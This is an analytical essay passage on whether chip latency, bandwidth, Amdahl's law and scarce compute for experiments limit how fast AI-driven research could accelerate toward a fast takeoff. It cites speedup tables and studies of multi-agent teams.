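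The limit of 550 tokens per second therefore applies to a particular kind of hardware, and specialised chips have already exceeded it. Even that limit would constrain a takeoff only loosely. Someone speaking at 150 words per minute produces about 3.3 tokens per second, so a model producing 550 is about 165 times as fast. Speech is only a rough measure of how quickly people think, but a communication limit that allows such speeds does not rule out a speed superintelligence.

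However, speed costs money. Anthropic charges twice as much for a mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). GPUs can also run faster than companies usually run them, up to eight times the standard speed according to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026).

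Generating tokens faster also speeds up a whole task by less than it speeds up the writing. Er reports that the Cerebras version of GPT-5.6 Sol finished a set of office tasks 5.6 times as fast as the ordinary version. Er also compares it with published output speeds and finds that it generates tokens 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5. But in a separate test, it answered 2,500 exam questions only about seven times as fast as Claude Fable 5, although the two models may have written answers of different lengths. An AI that does research also has to wait for programs to run and experiments to finish. If thinking and experiments each take half of a project's time, infinitely fast thinking only doubles the project's speed.

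Long tasks also slow reinforcement learning, because a model has to finish an attempt before it can learn from the result. At 550 tokens per second, an attempt of a million tokens takes 30 minutes, and 1,000 consecutive rounds take three weeks. Companies can shorten this by updating the model before all the attempts in a round have finished, but the model then learns from attempts made by slightly outdated versions of itself.

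### More copies

Many copies of a model can run with very little communication between them. By Erdil's figures, an efficient arrangement of 54 H100s can serve 247 users of DeepSeek v3 at once, each at 116 tokens per second. At that ratio, a site with the capacity of Colossus 2 could run about 5 million copies, though fewer if each had to keep a long text in memory. If every copy sent everything it wrote across the network, at about 4 bytes per token, the total would be 19 gigabits per second, about a fortieth of the capacity of one GPU's 800-gigabit connection.

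However, the copies could not all read one another's work, because each would have to read nearly 600 million tokens per second. Like neurons, agents can each take input from only a small fraction of the others, so a large team has to divide into groups that exchange summaries.

Work that has to happen in order also limits what a team can gain. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967. If a fraction p of a job can be split among N workers and the rest cannot, then:

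speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N)

| Share that can be split | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

If a tenth of AI research has to happen in sequence, a million copies would speed it up only tenfold. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) also accounts for the effort agents lose to coordination, by multiplying the number of agents by an efficiency below 1. At 50% efficiency, 1,000 agents do the work of 500. On a job that is 99% divisible, this lowers the speedup only from 91 to 83, because the sequential part already takes most of the time. Coordination would reduce the speedup much more if efficiency kept falling as the number of agents grew.

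*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested Amdahl's formula by timing teams of language models on tasks whose parts depended on one another to different degrees. The formula gave a reliable upper bound on the teams' speedup. Teams gained almost nothing on highly sequential tasks, and they fell well short of the bound even on highly parallel ones.

Adding agents can also make results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. Performance ranged from 81% higher than a single agent's on a financial task that divided easily to 70% lower on a planning task that had to be done step by step. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate well when one uses another like a tool, with a defined request and answer, but less well as long-lived equals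 with no clear hierarchy.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a scaling law for how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence, and in some teams that number has a fixed limit, however many agents are added. Such a limit can be low. By standard statistics, if the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.1, averaging the answers of 1,000 agents is only about as good as averaging ten independent ones.

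Even so, large teams have done impressive work on suitable problems. In September 2026, dozens of Anthropic's agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents later reproduced such a proof using a shared database. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 took 30 hours, probably for the same run, which would make it nearly nine times as fast. The newer model was also better, so the extra agents don't explain the whole speedup. A formal proof is unusually easy to divide, because each part has an exact statement and a program can check it without any discussion.

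AI research is harder to divide because the result of one experiment often determines what to try next. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to work that people do with AI and treats the novel part, which needs human judgement, as the part that cannot be split. It also mentions Gustafson's law, a more favourable measure that counts how many more problems a larger team can solve in the same time, instead of how much faster it can solve one. A thousand copies could pursue a thousand research ideas at once. How much this accelerates progress depends on whether the next advance comes from trying many ideas or from a long chain of discoveries. Extra copies would help less with a long chain, but faster models could complete it sooner.

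### Better algorithms

Better algorithms get more from the same chips, so they need no increase in communication. A company whose methods become six times as efficient can match the results of a 2 × 10^28 FLOP run with 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which Colossus 2 could perform in three months. The communication limits would stay the same in FLOP, but the company could train a better model within them.

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Outside estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Most of this year's models used less than 10^26 FLOP, a limit that includes reinforcement learning, according to a post in backslashN's thread. At 10^26 FLOP each, Colossus 2 could train 35 models in parallel every three months. Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency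 grows about sixfold a year. If that pace doubled, efficiency would grow 36-fold in a year, about as much as training compute grows in two years at recent rates.

But some of that progress may depend on growing compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts model is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense one in a run of 10^20 FLOP, but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If a company credits the new architecture with a fourfold gain, part of that gain came from building larger clusters. That part would be missing from a forecast in which only software improves. Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for a software-driven explosion, but guesses that the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and compute does not grow much in that time.

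### The dispute over compute for experiments

Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though most recent gains came from algorithms. If AI supplied unlimited researchers but the number of chips stayed the same, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

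Economists often describe such a bottleneck with this formula:

research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how well labour can replace compute. If compute stays fixed, the formula gives these gains in output:

| ρ | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| −0.4 | 4.9-fold | 5.7-fold |
| −0.2 | 10-fold | 32-fold |
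| 0 | 32-fold | no limit |

At ρ = −0.4, even infinitely many AI researchers would speed up progress by less than a factor of six. That could still fit several years of ordinary progress into one, but progress could not keep accelerating unless something else changed.

Davidson argued in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this bottleneck would probably not limit progress until late in an explosion. Estimates of ρ from ordinary industries may not apply to a research team that becomes vastly larger and smarter. Better researchers could also learn more from each experiment or get useful results from smaller ones. As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can also run more experiments at a given level of capability.

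Critics reply that small experiments can mislead. An invention that brings a 10% gain in a small run and a fourfold gain in a large one might never get a large test if researchers judged it by the small run. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses as much arithmetic as a million runs of 10^20 FLOP, so compute for full-size tests is always scarce.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily labour can replace compute. In the basic model, labour could replace compute easily. In a second model, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two were complements, so a shortage of compute would limit progress even with a huge supply of labour. The data did not show which model is right.

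Davidson's point about learning more from each experiment could matter a great deal. In the formula above, using experimental compute more efficiently has the same effect as having more of it, and critics say this compute is scarce. If AI researchers doubled that efficiency every three months, the same chips would be equivalent to 16 times as many after a year. But a gain on small experiments might not carry over to full-size ones.

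Larsen and Dean (2026) take a middle position in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company without the cap uses 64% of its compute for this research, so the cap would cut its research compute by about three-quarters. On their estimate, having less compute would slow an explosion considerably but not prevent it.

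Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic seems to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. That threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

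Compounding can make a takeoff fast because the steps keep getting shorter. If the first step takes six months and each later step takes half as long as the one before, any number of steps fits into a year. But each step includes experiments and training runs that have a minimum length, so the halving must eventually stop. For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, latency sets a minimum of only 4.6 hours, so the supply of chips would probably stop the halving first.

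The evidence for such acceleration is hard to judge from outside. Cotra relied on the public version of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from that version. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

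*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous thread on LessWrong, offers a rival interpretation. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, but neither company shows a second doubling. Both may therefore have sped up for the same reason, the move to large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic made later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also dates a 90% acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. If nostalgebraist is right, the doubling was a single jump and gives little reason to expect another.

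### Which takeoffs the limits weaken

Communication limits count most heavily against a takeoff that depends on one huge, tightly synchronised system. An AI could not become thousands of times more capable within weeks just by joining all the world's chips into a single training run. Distance rules out splitting each layer of the model across a continent, and many of the chips would sit idle while data was exchanged. The limits also count against a takeoff of a few days in which an AI repeatedly retrains itself from scratch. An AI could still change itself that quickly through lighter training or better tools, which don't require a full training run.

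Communication limits give little reason to doubt a takeoff over several months driven by better algorithms. Such a takeoff could happen on existing clusters, with training runs far below the latency wall and experiments run in parallel. The scarcity of compute for experiments and the time each experiment takes are stronger reasons for doubt. Cannell's argument that the brain is near a physical limit doesn't count against this kind of takeoff either, since it concerns energy and future hardware improvements.

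Bostrom's collective form is also largely unaffected by bandwidth limits, because its agents exchange so little data. It is limited by the order in which work has to happen, which would be the same even if every message arrived instantly. Latency does set an upper limit on the speed form, but today's specialised chips already generate text hundreds of times faster than people speak.

Slow communication would support Christiano's gradual view only if the gains had to come from ever larger machines, and Kaplan's account suggests that many gains now come from elsewhere. None of this shows that a fast takeoff will happen. The speed depends more on how steeply the returns to research fall as AI takes over the research, and the length of the wires between chips has little effect on that.
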